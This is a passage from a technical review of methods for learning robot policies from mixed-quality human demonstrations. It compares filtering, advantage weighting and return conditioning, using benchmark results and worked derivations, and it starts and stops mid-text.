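| All six | 300 | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 |

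On Square, discarding the weaker operators' work by keeping only the best 100 of 300 recordings raises plain BC's success rate from 52.7% to 58.7%, but lowers that of BC with memory from 78.0% to 66.0%. The evidence for the drop is stronger than the evidence for the gain. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and the 6-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation between runs for plain BC on all 300 recordings, which was 6.6 points. The 12-point drop is large compared with the standard deviations for BC with memory, which were 2.8 and 4.3 points. All the figures are somewhat optimistic because the study reports the best version of each policy found during training.

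On Square, adding 100 recordings from the worst operators to the 100 best lowered plain BC's score by 12 points but raised the score of BC with memory by 7. BC with memory reached 74.0% with the okay operators' recordings added and 73.3% with the worst operators', so it hardly mattered who made the extra recordings. One possible reason is that a policy with memory can use the preceding movements to identify whose style it is following, whereas plain BC blends the styles together. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar reason why their transformer needs earlier steps as input. The less skilled operators' recordings probably also contain more corrections, which would help the robot recover when it goes wrong.

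Demonstration quality still matters. Mandlekar and colleagues also had one proficient operator record 200 demonstrations of Square. Plain BC reached 78.7% on these and BC with memory reached 84.0%, both better than on the 300 mixed recordings. This operator took 151 steps on average, compared with 185 for the better group, 265 for the okay group and 357 for the worse group. Skill and consistency go together in these recordings, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

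The difficulty of the task affects how much data a designer can discard without losing much performance. With only a fifth of the recordings, BC with memory still learned the Can task and an easier cube-lifting task well, succeeding 75% to 100% of the time. On Square and a two-arm task, it performed much worse with a fifth or even half of the data than with all of it.

### Matched successes and failures

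The study's Can-Paired dataset comes close to ranking attempts within a starting condition. One experienced operator recorded a success and a failure from each of 100 starting positions, producing the failures by throwing the can out of the robot's reach. The two attempts in a pair are similar until the can is in the gripper. Mandlekar and colleagues expected that any method using outcomes would learn this task almost perfectly.

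None did. BCQ learns action values and picks the best of several actions resembling the demonstrator's, while CQL keeps its value estimates low for actions missing from the log. Both fell short of plain BC's 64%. BC with memory, which also ignores the outcome, reached 70.0%. IRIS did best, at 75.3%, using learned values to choose short-term goals and a policy with memory to reach them.

Filtered BC would have been easy to apply, since the label identifies the 100 good recordings exactly. Mandlekar and colleagues do not report that test, but they note that BC with memory is nearly perfect when trained on 100 good recordings of the same task from their proficient operator. Deleting the failures would therefore probably have beaten every method they tried. But the failures in Can-Paired are deliberate throws, and real mistakes are harder to tell from good actions.

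BCQ and CQL did poorly across the human data. CQL never exceeded 2.7% on Square or 30.7% on Can in any row of the table. Mixed skill doesn't fully explain this, because on the proficient operator's recordings of Square, BCQ reached 50.0% and CQL 5.3%, against 78.7% for plain BC. These methods have little to learn from when every attempt earns the same reward, but that doesn't explain their results on Can-Paired, where rewards differ between attempts.

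### Filtering by return on standard benchmarks

Most early results on filtered BC come from D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated tasks. Its scores are scaled so that 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) compared cloning a whole log with cloning only the top 10% of its trajectories by return or, in the AntMaze navigation tasks, only the successful ones. People recorded the three Kitchen logs, which involve household jobs such as opening a microwave, and programs produced the others.

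| Log | What it contains | Whole log | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, complete | Every recording does all the jobs in order | 65.0 | 4.0 |
| Kitchen, partial | Some recordings do | 38.0 | 66.0 |
| Kitchen, mixed | No recording does | 51.5 | 40.0 |
| AntMaze, average | Routes through mazes, many missing the goal | 16.7 | 41.4 |
| Walking robots, random | Random actions | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Walking robots, medium | One mediocre policy | 56.9 | 58.1 |
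| Walking robots, medium-replay | The training history of a mediocre policy | 26.9 | 59.7 |
| Walking robots, medium-expert | A mediocre policy and an expert | 71.7 | 104.3 |

Filtering gives large gains when a log mixes good and bad trajectories, as in the partial Kitchen log or the one that includes an expert, but little when the trajectories are all about equally good or bad. It can also hurt when the data are carefully made human demonstrations. On the complete Kitchen log, the score fell from 65 to 4. That log is small and every recording in it completes the whole task, so keeping only a tenth of it discards mostly good data.

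Chen and colleagues varied the fraction of trajectories they cloned, keeping those with the highest scores. Over eight D4RL logs from simulated robots, the average score was 39.5 with all the data, 49.4 with the top 40%, 52.7 with the top 25% and 56.7 with the top 10%. Part of this rise may come from a weak baseline. On one log, their clone of all the data scored 4.3 and their clone of the top 10% scored 40.8, but the carefully tuned clone of Emmons and colleagues scored 36.6 on the log of the same name without any filtering.

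Filtering had the opposite effect on Atari games, where Chen and colleagues used 1% of a much larger log. In Pong, the policy scored 85.2 when trained on all of this data, 72.7 on the top 40%, 13.3 on the top 25% and 2.5 on the top 10%, on a scale where a professional player scores 100.

Even a small number of successes can be enough if the task is simple. Chen and colleagues also used a small grid world in which the player has to pick up a key in one room to open a door later. Random play succeeds 3.1% of the time, so 1,000 random attempts contain about 31 successes. A policy cloned from only the successes opened the door 69.9% of the time, compared with 1.4% for one cloned from all the attempts. With 10,000 attempts, about 310 of them successful, the policy cloned from only the successes reached 95.1%.

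### When good and bad attempts earn similar scores

Sorting by return works badly if skilled and unskilled attempts get similar scores. This happened in the Real Robot Challenge, a 2022 competition in which a robot with three fingers had to push a cube to a target or lift it into a given position. For each task the organisers supplied a log that mixed the work of an expert program with that of weaker ones. The returns of the two groups were far apart for pushing but overlapped heavily for lifting. Wang, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Expert Behavior in Offline Training Datasets Improves Behavioral Cloning*, report these average scores:

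| Data cloned | Push | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| All | 497 | 489 |
| Top 50% by return | 623 | 492 |
| Top 10% by return | 541 | 503 |
| Chosen by a classifier | 618 | 917 |

For lifting, neither threshold worked because the top 10% was mostly expert data but too small to train a robust policy, and the top 50% included too much data from the weaker programs. The solution was to find the expert's other attempts, including those with poor scores.

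Wang and colleagues first took the top 10% of attempts by return as presumed expert data. They then made bad examples by pairing recorded situations with random actions, random situations with expert actions, and random situations with random actions. A neural network learned to tell the two sets apart, then estimated the probability that each step of every logged attempt came from the expert. Attempts with an average probability above 0.95 became the expert data for the next round of training. After four rounds, the selection for the lifting task had stabilized, and they trained a policy to imitate it. Each score in the table comes from only 15 trials, but a gain of more than 400 points is too large to be chance. With extra training data made by rotating the recordings, the lifting score rose to 1,038, and the team won the competition.

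This method still uses the return, but only to find the first examples. A follow-up paper, *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Wang, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023), needed just the top 0.4% of attempts to start the process. The organisers had by then revealed which program produced each attempt, and the improved classifier was right for 99.2% of the lifting attempts on the real robot. According to the paper, simple filtering by return is good enough when the expert performs clearly better than the rest, the share of expert data is known and the rewards have little noise. In the pushing task, keeping the top half by return did slightly better than the classifier (0.85 against 0.83 on a normalised scale).

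These classifiers distinguish between demonstrators rather than identify mistakes. Each attempt gets a single label, on the assumption that the same program controlled it throughout and behaved consistently. A person's skill varies within an attempt, so such a classifier would keep an expert's slips and discard a novice's good grips. It could also reject a second expert who works in a different style. In one of the follow-up's tests, the log mixed two equally good programs with different habits, and the classifier had to pick out only one.

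### Filtering human recordings since 2025

Discarding failures is still a common first step with human data. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* describes a dataset with thousands of failed attempts, but uses only the successful teleoperated attempts to train π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy, to perform the tasks by itself.

Researchers now mostly work on choosing among the recordings that remain. The review in *TUCO* (2026) divides methods into those that score a demonstration by its own properties, such as how steadily the task progresses, and those that estimate its effect on the trained robot. Demo-SCORE, which judges human demonstrations by the robot's successes and failures, is in the second group.

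*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) scores demonstrations directly. People without robotics expertise, including an older adult, taught a robot arm to open a microwave. For each participant, the researchers trained one version of π0.5 on all the demonstrations and another on the 60% with the highest automatic quality scores. The version trained on the filtered data succeeded more often, but each version had only 20 test runs, so a small gain could be due to chance.

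*Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects the trained policy. Training on the highest-scoring half of the trajectories gave 93.3% success on a real robot, well above training on all of them. A competing selection method reached only 20% on the same task. The paper notes that a selection can do worse than the full dataset because fewer trajectories remain. *CUPID* (2025) also uses influence functions and found that removing demonstrations with a spurious correlation helped in a bookshelf task. A spurious correlation is a coincidental pattern in the recordings that a policy might learn to act on. Demonstrations containing one can be successful and skilful, so outcome labels would not identify them.

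These studies keep half or more of the recordings, far more than the top 10% kept in the early benchmarks. That fits the evidence from robomimic and the Kitchen logs, where the datasets were also small and mostly good. All of this work is on robots, so it is weak evidence for what fraction to keep from recordings of people at a computer.

A filter also depends on the accuracy of its test. *Imitating What Works* (2026) trains robots on videos of people, after checking in simulation whether a robot arm could carry out each movement with a given grasp. Policies performed much worse when the training data included movements that failed this check. But in a stirring task, the simulator ignored collisions with the pot, so the filter kept some movements the robot should not copy, and these collisions caused many of the failures on the real robot.

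*FailPatch* (2026) applies a stricter test to a robot's own attempts. From each set of 50 successful attempts, it excludes those in which the robot visibly collided with something, reached for the wrong object first, stalled for a long time or had to retry a placement. This removed 4 to 7 attempts per task. Applying the same rule to human recordings would catch some mistakes that a success label misses, but it would also delete the recoveries that teach a robot how to try again.

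Failures can be useful too. *Failing Forward* (2026) trains a robot on both its successful and failed attempts, using the failures to learn which actions to steer away from. The robot's success rate improved on both short and long tasks. However, these failures were the robot's own. A person's failed attempt may contain many correct actions before the one that ruined it, and the robot should not learn to avoid those correct actions.

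## Weighting each action by its estimated advantage

Filtering keeps or drops a whole attempt, including both its good and bad actions. Advantage weighting gives each action its own weight, so a mistake can count for less even if the attempt succeeded.

### Deriving the weight

Peng and colleagues start from a trust-region problem like the one that Russo showed filtering to solve. They look for the policy with the highest average advantage among those close to the behaviour policy μ. Unlike Russo, they measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the designer controls how far the policy may move. For a single state, the problem is to

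maximise Σ_a π(a) A(a), subject to Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/μ(a)) ≤ ε.

Let β be the Lagrange multiplier for this limit and α the one for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

A(a) − β log(π(a)/μ(a)) − β − α = 0.

Solving for π(a) gives the best policy:

π*(a) = μ(a) × exp(A(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier β is usually called the temperature. A high temperature leaves the policy close to what the demonstrators did, and a low one concentrates it on the action with the highest advantage. An action that nobody took has μ(a) = 0 and keeps a probability of zero, as it does under filtering.

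The designer has recordings of the demonstrators but no formula for μ. This turns out not to matter. Training a network π_θ to match π* means maximising the average of log π_θ(a) over actions drawn from π*, which is the same as averaging exp(A(a)/β) × log π_θ(a)/Z over actions drawn from μ. The log already consists of actions drawn from μ, so the loss is

L(θ) = − Σ exp(A(s,a)/β) × log π_θ(a|s),

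summed over every recorded pair of state and action. This is the behavioural cloning loss with a weight on each term. The formula leaves out Z, which differs from state to state and is hard to compute from a log. In any one state, the best mix of actions is the same without it, but some states end up counting for more than others.

### The algorithm

Advantage-weighted regression, as Peng and colleagues call the method, takes five steps on a fixed log:

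1. Estimate the return from each recorded step. The simplest estimate is the reward that the attempt went on to collect.
2. Train a network V(s) to predict these returns from the state, by least squares.
3. Subtract V(s) from the return to get an estimated advantage, and compute the weight exp(advantage/β).
4. Cap the weight, because a few enormous weights can make training unstable.
5. Clone the log with these weights.

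Peng and colleagues used β = 0.05 and a cap of 20. For the first step they preferred the TD(λ) estimate, which is less noisy and blends the collected reward with the network's own predictions for later states. They designed the method for programs that keep gathering new attempts, but they also ran it on fixed logs of a million steps each, recorded from trained programs controlling simulated bodies. The resulting policies matched or outperformed the programs that made the logs.

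The effect of leaving out Z is visible in the earlier log of easy and hard starts, where operators succeeded in 480 of 500 attempts from the front of the table and 300 of 500 from the back. A success from the front is only 0.04 above the expected outcome, so at β = 0.1 its weight is 1.5. A success from the back is 0.40 above and would get a weight of 55, which the cap reduces to 20. The back then receives 89% of the total weight, whereas filtering left the robot short of examples from this harder position.

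### One attempt's outcome or an average over many

In the original cup log, the advantages are +0.12 for the firm grip and −0.28 for the edge grip. With β = 0.1, the weights are exp(1.2) = 3.32 and exp(−2.8) = 0.061. The firm grip's new share is

(0.7 × 3.32) / (0.7 × 3.32 + 0.3 × 0.061) = 99.2%.

A robot with this policy would succeed 89.7% of the time, almost the 90% it would get by always gripping firmly. Filtering reached only 82.3%.

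But these advantages come from averaging over 700 firm grips and 300 edge grips. The simplest version of the algorithm uses each attempt's own outcome instead. Every success then has an estimated advantage of 1 − 0.78 = 0.22 and a weight of 9.03, whichever grip the operator used, and every failure has an estimated advantage of −0.78 and a weight of 0.0004. The failures have almost no influence, and the 150 edge grips that happened to work count as much as the successful firm grips. The firm grip's share is 630/780, or 80.8%, the same as filtering out the failures would give.

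Lowering the temperature doesn't help:

| β | Firm share, true advantages | Firm share, each attempt's own outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7% | 76.2% |
| 0.3 | 89.9% | 80.3% |
| 0.1 | 99.2% | 80.8% |
| 0.05 | 99.99% | 80.8% |

The average of an exponential is not the exponential of the average, so a single return gives a biased weight. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this bias, though they found single returns effective in their experiments. Physics simulators have little randomness, so one return was probably a fair guide there, but it is a poor guide when the same grip succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next.

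With graded scores, weighting by sampled returns can make the policy worse, not just fail to improve it. *Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) describes a bandit whose first arm pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and whose second always pays 0.9. Two-thirds of the pulls in the log are of the first arm. Weighting by sampled returns favours this worse arm at every temperature β. Its share of the pulls never drops below 58%, and it approaches 100% as β falls, because only the first arm ever pays 1.

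The large gain in the cup example therefore depends on a critic, a network that estimates Q or V by averaging over similar attempts. The critic has to generalise, because if it is flexible enough to memorise each attempt's outcome, its estimate of Q is just that outcome and the weighting reduces to filtering. The exponential also magnifies the critic's errors, so an error of 0.1 in the advantage changes the weight by a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by 7.4 at β = 0.05.

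### Variants with a learned Q

Most later methods keep the weighted cloning step but estimate the advantage differently. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) replaces the sampled return with a learned Q(s,a). It trains the Q network towards the next reward plus the network's own estimate of Q at the next state, for an action that the current policy would choose there. This technique, called bootstrapping, allows a critic to combine the good parts of different attempts.

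Bootstrapping is risky with a fixed log. If the policy chooses an action that nobody recorded, there is no data to correct its value estimate, and any error spreads back to the estimates for earlier states. Cloning recorded actions keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

Nair and colleagues tested their method on simulated tasks in which a five-fingered hand had to turn a pen, open a door or move a ball. They started with 25 human demonstrations of each task, added 500 attempts by a policy cloned from those demonstrations, then let the robot practise further. It learned the pen task after the equivalent of 20 minutes of practice, and the method outperformed advantage-weighted regression. Most of the variety in the recorded data came from the cloned policy's attempts, so the results are only weak evidence of how well a critic learns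 from human demonstrations alone.

Wang, Novikov and colleagues estimate the advantage by subtracting the average Q of several actions sampled from the current policy from the Q of the recorded action. They also try a binary weight, which is 1 if the advantage is positive and 0 otherwise. Applied to the cup log with the true advantages, the binary rule keeps all 700 firm grips and drops all 300 edge grips. A success filter drops 70 of the firm grips and keeps 150 of the edge grips.

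Neither weight was better on every task. On a simple simulated task, keeping a two-legged robot standing, plain cloning scored 386, the exponential weight 797 and the binary weight 881. On a much harder one, running with a humanoid body, the same three methods scored 382, 586 and 412. The binary weight kept only 10% to 12% of the actions in the log for the running task, which Wang and colleagues suspect was too little to learn from, but the exponential weight still copies mediocre actions to some extent.

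This method depends heavily on the quality of the critic. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) added a second Q network and used the lower of the two estimates. It also added layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale. Removing the second Q network reduced performance by 20.8%, and removing layer normalisation reduced it by 16.5%.

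Implicit Q-learning, which Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine introduced in 2021, avoids evaluating unrecorded actions. It fits V(s) to the Q of recorded actions by minimizing a squared error weighted by τ when Q is above V and by 1 − τ when Q is below V. The resulting V is called an expectile. With τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average, which is 0.78 in the cup log. With τ = 0.9, it rises to 0.88, close to the better grip's 0.90. The target for Q at the previous step is the reward plus this V.

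The higher V changes the credit that earlier actions receive. A good approach to the cup now gets the value of what a careful operator could do next, instead of what the operators did on average. The comparison between the two grips stays the same, since their advantages still differ by 0.4. Q is still fitted with an ordinary squared error, so lucky and unlucky outcomes of the same action average out. The last step is the usual cloning with exponential weights.

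### Why human logs are hard for a critic

A critic can only compare actions if the log contains different actions in similar states. Competent people usually do the same task in much the same way, and camera images never repeat exactly. When every attempt in the log succeeds, a plain success label makes all the weights equal, and the method becomes ordinary cloning. The poor results of BCQ and CQL in the last section are another reason to doubt that critics will help with human recordings.

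Rewards in human logs are also sparse, often a single success mark after hundreds of steps. If one grip succeeds 90% of the time and another 50%, it takes about nine attempts with each for the difference to reach two standard errors. Most mistakes affect the success rate far less. If one way of reaching for the cup lowers it from 79% to 77%, reaching the same threshold takes about 3,400 attempts with each. A network can pool evidence from related situations, but 200 recordings contain only 200 outcomes.

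People also act on what they remember. An operator who has just felt the cup slip may slow down and tighten the grip, although the camera shows the same scene as before. A critic that receives only the current image averages the two situations together and assigns the action a value that is right for neither. Giving the critic earlier observations can fix this. Wang and colleagues used networks with memory on tasks that needed it. In one, a simulated rodent has to tap twice with the right interval between taps, and the binary weight scored 615, compared with 325 for plain cloning with the same kind of memory. However, the more history the state includes, the fewer recorded moments resemble each other, and the less the critic has to average over.

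### Finding a few expert actions in a very noisy log

Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, tested how much bad data a learned critic can tolerate. They trained programs on five simulated control tasks, pausing at intervals to record the programs' behaviour. They sorted the recordings into five levels of performance and mixed them into nine logs for each task. The noisiest log that still included expert data contained 100,000 expert steps, 350,000 middling or good steps, and 6.5 million steps from the two worst levels, or 65 of these worst steps for every expert step. Another log contained only steps from the two worst levels.

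Grigsby and Qi first tried nine versions of the exponential weight on three walking and running tasks from D4RL. The version that scored highest on one task, at 4,509, scored lowest on another, at 26, where the best version scored 3,622. They therefore used the binary weight in the rest of their experiments.

They found that the critic gave a negative advantage to more than half of a typical log, and sometimes to 90%. If a training batch has 512 steps and the filter rejects nine-tenths of them, the policy learns from about 51, which makes training unsteady. Many of the other estimates were so close to zero that noise determined whether the filter kept those steps. In the cup example, once the policy always grips firmly, a recorded firm grip is no better than the policy's own choice, so its true advantage is zero and a small error in the critic can make the filter reject it.

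Grigsby and Qi trained the critic on batches of steps sampled evenly from the log, but for the policy's batches they favoured steps with a high estimated advantage. The table gives scores out of 1,000, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Log | Plain cloning | Binary weight | With favoured sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | Good and expert only | 795 | 834 | 859 |
| Two-legged walking | Expert outnumbered 65 to 1 | 69 | 502 | 828 |
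| Two-legged walking | Two worst levels only | 44 | 467 | 538 |
| Four-legged walking | Good and expert only | 689 | 729 | 658 |
| Four-legged walking | Expert outnumbered 65 to 1 | 99 | 540 | 728 |
| Four-legged walking | Two worst levels only | 101 | 393 | 746 |
| Reaching a target | Good and expert only | 134 | 451 | 137 |
| Reaching a target | Expert outnumbered 65 to 1 | 17 | 947 | 961 |
| Reaching a target | Two worst levels only | 26 | 936 | 945 |

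On the noisy logs, the critic recovers most of the performance that cloning loses, and it can produce a fairly good policy from attempts that were all poor. Gains are smaller on the good logs, and on the reaching task the method did far worse with good data than with bad. Grigsby and Qi say that favoured sampling can overfit on high-quality logs. The critic may also have learned little because the good data lacked bad actions to compare with the good ones.

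Human logs usually resemble the good ones in this respect, and they are much smaller. The simulated tasks also pay a reward at every step, which gave their critics far more information than a success label would. The bad actions came from half-trained programs rather than from someone who knew the task and made mistakes. In a separate test, Grigsby and Qi filled 90% of a log with the worst possible actions for driving an underpowered car up a hill. The binary weight alone failed, probably because the critic overestimated the value of actions that appeared so often, but with favoured sampling the car reached the top.

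### When offline reinforcement learning beats cloning

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, by Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), examines more generally when rewards are worth using. "Offline" means the learner has a fixed log and cannot practise. If the log comes from a perfect expert and nothing else is known about the task, no method can guarantee a better result than plain cloning. Any loss then comes from situations missing from the log, where rewards don't show what to do.

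One exception is a task with few critical states, where only a few actions are good enough. A robot reaching for a cup can take many paths, but it has to close its fingers in the right place. In the non-critical states, a reward-based method can learn any of the good actions, while cloning is trained to reproduce exactly what the demonstrator did. Kumar and colleagues prove that a reward-based method can do at least as well as cloning on such tasks, assuming that the log covers all the states well.

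Noise in the log can also favour reinforcement learning, especially in long tasks. The upper limit on lost return grows in proportion to the number of steps, H, for cloning. For a cautious reinforcement-learning method, it can grow with the square root of H, provided the log covers the situations that the best policy would meet. Making a task 100 times longer then raises the limit 100 times for cloning and 10 times for reinforcement learning. This difference remains even if cloning gets expert data and reinforcement learning gets an equal amount of noisy data, because the noisy attempts include what happens after a mistake. Filtering out the bad attempts before cloning does not remove the dependence on H.

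Kumar and colleagues used CQL for their large experiments. Like advantage-weighting methods, CQL relies on a learned critic, but it does not weight actions by their advantage. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. The expert data came from a scripted program for the first three tasks and from people for the last four. The noisy logs include failed attempts and are as large as the expert logs.

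| Task | Cloning, expert log | CQL, expert log, untuned | CQL, expert log, tuned | CQL, noisy log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Hammer (human) | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 | – |
| Door (human) | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 | – |
| Pen (human) | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 | – |
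| Relocate (human) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

The gains from noisy scripted data are very large. On the human data, CQL did no better than cloning, and sometimes worse, until Kumar and colleagues tuned it. After tuning, the two were roughly level, with CQL 7 points higher on the hammer task and 7 points lower on the door task, and standard deviations between runs of 5 to 9 points. The comparison slightly favours cloning, because its figures come from the best version found during training, whereas CQL was tuned using only the log, with no extra trials on the robot.

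Their analysis also applies to advantage weighting. If the critic estimates the value of the demonstrators' own behaviour, the weighted clone makes one step of policy improvement over that behaviour. When good actions are rare in the log, several rounds of estimating values and reweighting can do much better than one, particularly in long tasks where the learner has to join parts of different attempts. Small grid-world tests supported this when the data were noisy.

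### Recent filtering and weighting methods

A filter and a critic can be combined. *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drops every episode whose average reward is below the log's average, then trains existing methods, including implicit Q-learning, on the rest. The paper reports better results than with the full logs, which mixed episodes from random, mediocre and expert programs. On the cup log, filtering out failures first would leave the critic unable to distinguish the two grips, because both would have a success rate of 100% and an advantage of zero. Filtering before training a critic makes sense only if the remaining attempts still have different scores.

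The hierarchical method HABC, from Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, gets two signals out of a single success label. One part of its critic estimates p, the probability that the current attempt will still succeed, and learns from both successes and failures. The other estimates how many steps remain until success and learns only from successful data. At each step, A_v is the change in the log-odds of success. A_e is the reduction in the estimated steps remaining, minus the one step just spent. The weight is

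g = 1 + tanh((1 − p) × A_v + p × A_e),

which always lies between 0 and 2. When success is in doubt, the weight depends mostly on whether the action improved the odds, and when success is likely, mostly on whether it saved time. Suppose that p stays at 0.9. If the estimated time remaining falls from 100 steps to 99, the robot is progressing as expected and the weight is 1. If the estimate stays at 100, as it might during a fumble, the weight drops to 0.28, and if it falls to 97, the weight rises to 1.95. A success label alone would treat all three actions the same.

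Fang and colleagues also deal with attempts in which a person takes over from the robot. If the person rescues the attempt, labelling all of it a success would reward the robot for the mistake that made the rescue necessary. HABC therefore applies the outcome label only to what the robot does after the last takeover.

They tested the method on three two-armed tasks: zipping a marker into a pouch, putting a bottle in a paper bag and packing snacks into a drawstring bag. Each task began with 200 human demonstrations, and the robot then practised in rounds of 100 attempts. After the first phase of practice, success rates were 60%, 78% and 22%, compared with 36%, 44% and 12% for a policy trained only on the demonstrations. With further rounds, the best versions reached 92%, 88% and 38%. Each figure comes from 50 trials, so the first-phase gain on the snack task, from 6 successes to 11, could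 be due to chance.

Part of the improvement must come from the extra data, since the demonstration-only policy had no practice. Fang and colleagues gave two other methods the same amount of practice as HABC, so these are a better comparison. One imitated only the demonstrations and human corrections, and the other kept the robot's actions only if their estimated advantage passed a threshold. Even a simplified HABC with only the success-probability part beat both on every task. Adding the time estimate shortened successful attempts by 55, 162 and 32 frames.

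HABC applies these weights to the robot's own successful attempts and gives its failures a weight of zero. In later rounds it can also weight the human corrections. Their weights averaged 1.0, 1.1 and 0.95 on the three tasks, so the critic rarely lowered them by much. The original 200 demonstrations always count in full, including any mistakes in them.

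## Training on everything and asking for a high return

Advantage weighting needs a critic, and most human logs contain little for a critic to learn from. Return conditioning trains on every recording, good or bad, without one.

### The procedure

1. Label each recorded step with its return R_t, which papers on this method usually call the return-to-go.
2. Train a policy on all the recordings to predict the action from the state and R_t. The loss is the cloning loss with one more input: L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(a_t | s_t, R_t).
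3. At run time, choose a target return and give it to the policy along with the first state.
4. After each action, subtract the reward that has just arrived from the target, and give the policy what remains.

Subtracting each reward from the target keeps it consistent with the returns used in training. Suppose every step earns a reward of −1 and the user asks for −200, which means finishing within 200 steps. After 50 steps the target is −150, which matches the return used in training for recorded moments with 150 steps left. In the original cup log, the only reward comes at the end, so the target stays at 1 until then.

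### Decision transformers and a simpler network

The decision transformer of Chen and colleagues receives the last K steps as 3K tokens, with a return-to-go, a state and an action for each step. A separate layer for each kind of token turns it into a vector of a common size, and the model adds a learned code for the time step. The model predicts each action using only the tokens before it.

On nine D4RL datasets of simulated walking robots, Decision Transformer had an average score of 74.7, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for plain cloning. On Atari, it scored close to CQL or better in three of four games, but far lower in the fourth, Q*bert, where it scored 15.4 and CQL scored 104.2. Removing the earlier steps from its input cut its Pong score from 106.1 to 2.5.

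In human logs, the label often arrives only at the end. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of such a delay by moving all the rewards in a log of a hopping robot to the last step. CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the decision transformer's fell only from 107.6 to 107.3. Relabelling attaches the late reward to every step at once, whereas a critic has to pass it back step by step.

Emmons and colleagues replaced the transformer with an ordinary network with two hidden layers. Their version, RvS, takes only the current state and the average reward still to be collected per remaining step as input. It averaged 54.7 on twelve walking-robot logs, against 57.0 for the decision transformer. Kumar, Peng and Levine had concluded in 2019 that return conditioning also needed advantage weighting to work well. Emmons and colleagues got good results without it and suspect that earlier work had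 not found the right combination of a large network and regularisation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) takes the RvS results as a sign that the conditioning matters more than the transformer. However, filtered BC scored 56.2 on the same logs, so using the outcome at all may be what mattered.

*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) argues that a Decision Transformer needs only the current return-to-go as input, and that including all the earlier ones makes it perform worse.

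### The policy behind a target

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out what a perfectly trained policy does when the user asks for a return g:

π(a|s,g) = μ(a|s) × P(g|s,a) / P(g|s)

The policy multiplies the operators' frequency for each action by a ratio, which is how often that action led to a return of g divided by how often the operators' actions did on average. With a success label and g = 1, the ratio is Q/V, which gives the same formula as imitating successes. Asking the cup robot for a return of 1 therefore gives a firm grip 80.8% of the time and an edge grip 19.2%, the same as filtering. Asking for 0 gives the mix of grips among the failures, 31.8% firm and 68.2% edge.

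With unlimited data, the failed attempts affect only what the robot does when someone asks for a low return, and both filtering and return conditioning still imitate edge grips that happened to work. In practice, any difference between the methods comes from what the network learns from low-return recordings. An operator who drops the cup has still shown how to reach for it, and the network can use this when asked for a high return because the same parameters serve both targets. But the network has to learn how behaviour changes with the return as well as how to do the task. For conditioning, Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound on lost return depends on all N trajectories in the log, rather than just the ρN that filtering keeps. They expect conditioning to do better than filtering when poor attempts still contain useful information about the task.

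The early evidence on scarce data supported this. In the key-and-door game, with 1,000 random attempts to train on, cloning only the successful ones worked 69.9% of the time and the decision transformer 71.8%. With 10,000 attempts, the two were again about equal. The gap was wide on the small Atari logs. In Breakout, the decision transformer scored 267.5, while cloning scored at most 138.9, whatever fraction of the log Chen and colleagues kept.

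Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found no such benefit on robots. They used two robomimic logs made by half-trained programs, in which 244 of 1,500 and 716 of 3,900 attempts succeed. Filtered BC with a small network averaged 89% and the decision transformer 86%. Training the decision transformer on the successes alone gave 91%, so the thousands of failures did not help it. On nine D4RL logs with the reward moved to the end, filtered BC averaged 78.2 and the decision transformer 75.4. Training it on only the top 10% gave a slightly lower score of 72.9. Most of these gaps are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the results are best read as a tie, as the formula predicts for a success label. The decision transformer took about three times as long to train as filtered BC.

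A compromise is to train on all the recordings but favour the more useful ones. *E²DT* (2026) does this for robot manipulation, choosing training trajectories for a decision transformer by their quality and diversity.

### When the robot gets the return it is asked for

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved a guarantee. Let f(s) be the target that the policy receives in state s, H the number of steps and J the average return that the policy achieves, with each reward between 0 and 1. The theorem has three assumptions:

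- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the operators' attempts earn exactly the target return.
- **Near determinism.** Each action in each state has one usual result, and the chance of any other next state or reward is at most ε.
- **Consistency.** The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

The average shortfall then has an upper limit:

E[f(s₁)] − J ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

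The case ε = 0 shows why. By the Bayes formula, the policy's probability for the first action contains the fraction P(target | s₁, a₁) / P(target | s₁). If the action always leads to the same next state, the top of this fraction equals P(remaining target | s₂), which is also the bottom of the fraction for the second action. The two cancel, and so do all the later pairs. The probability of a whole sequence of actions is then

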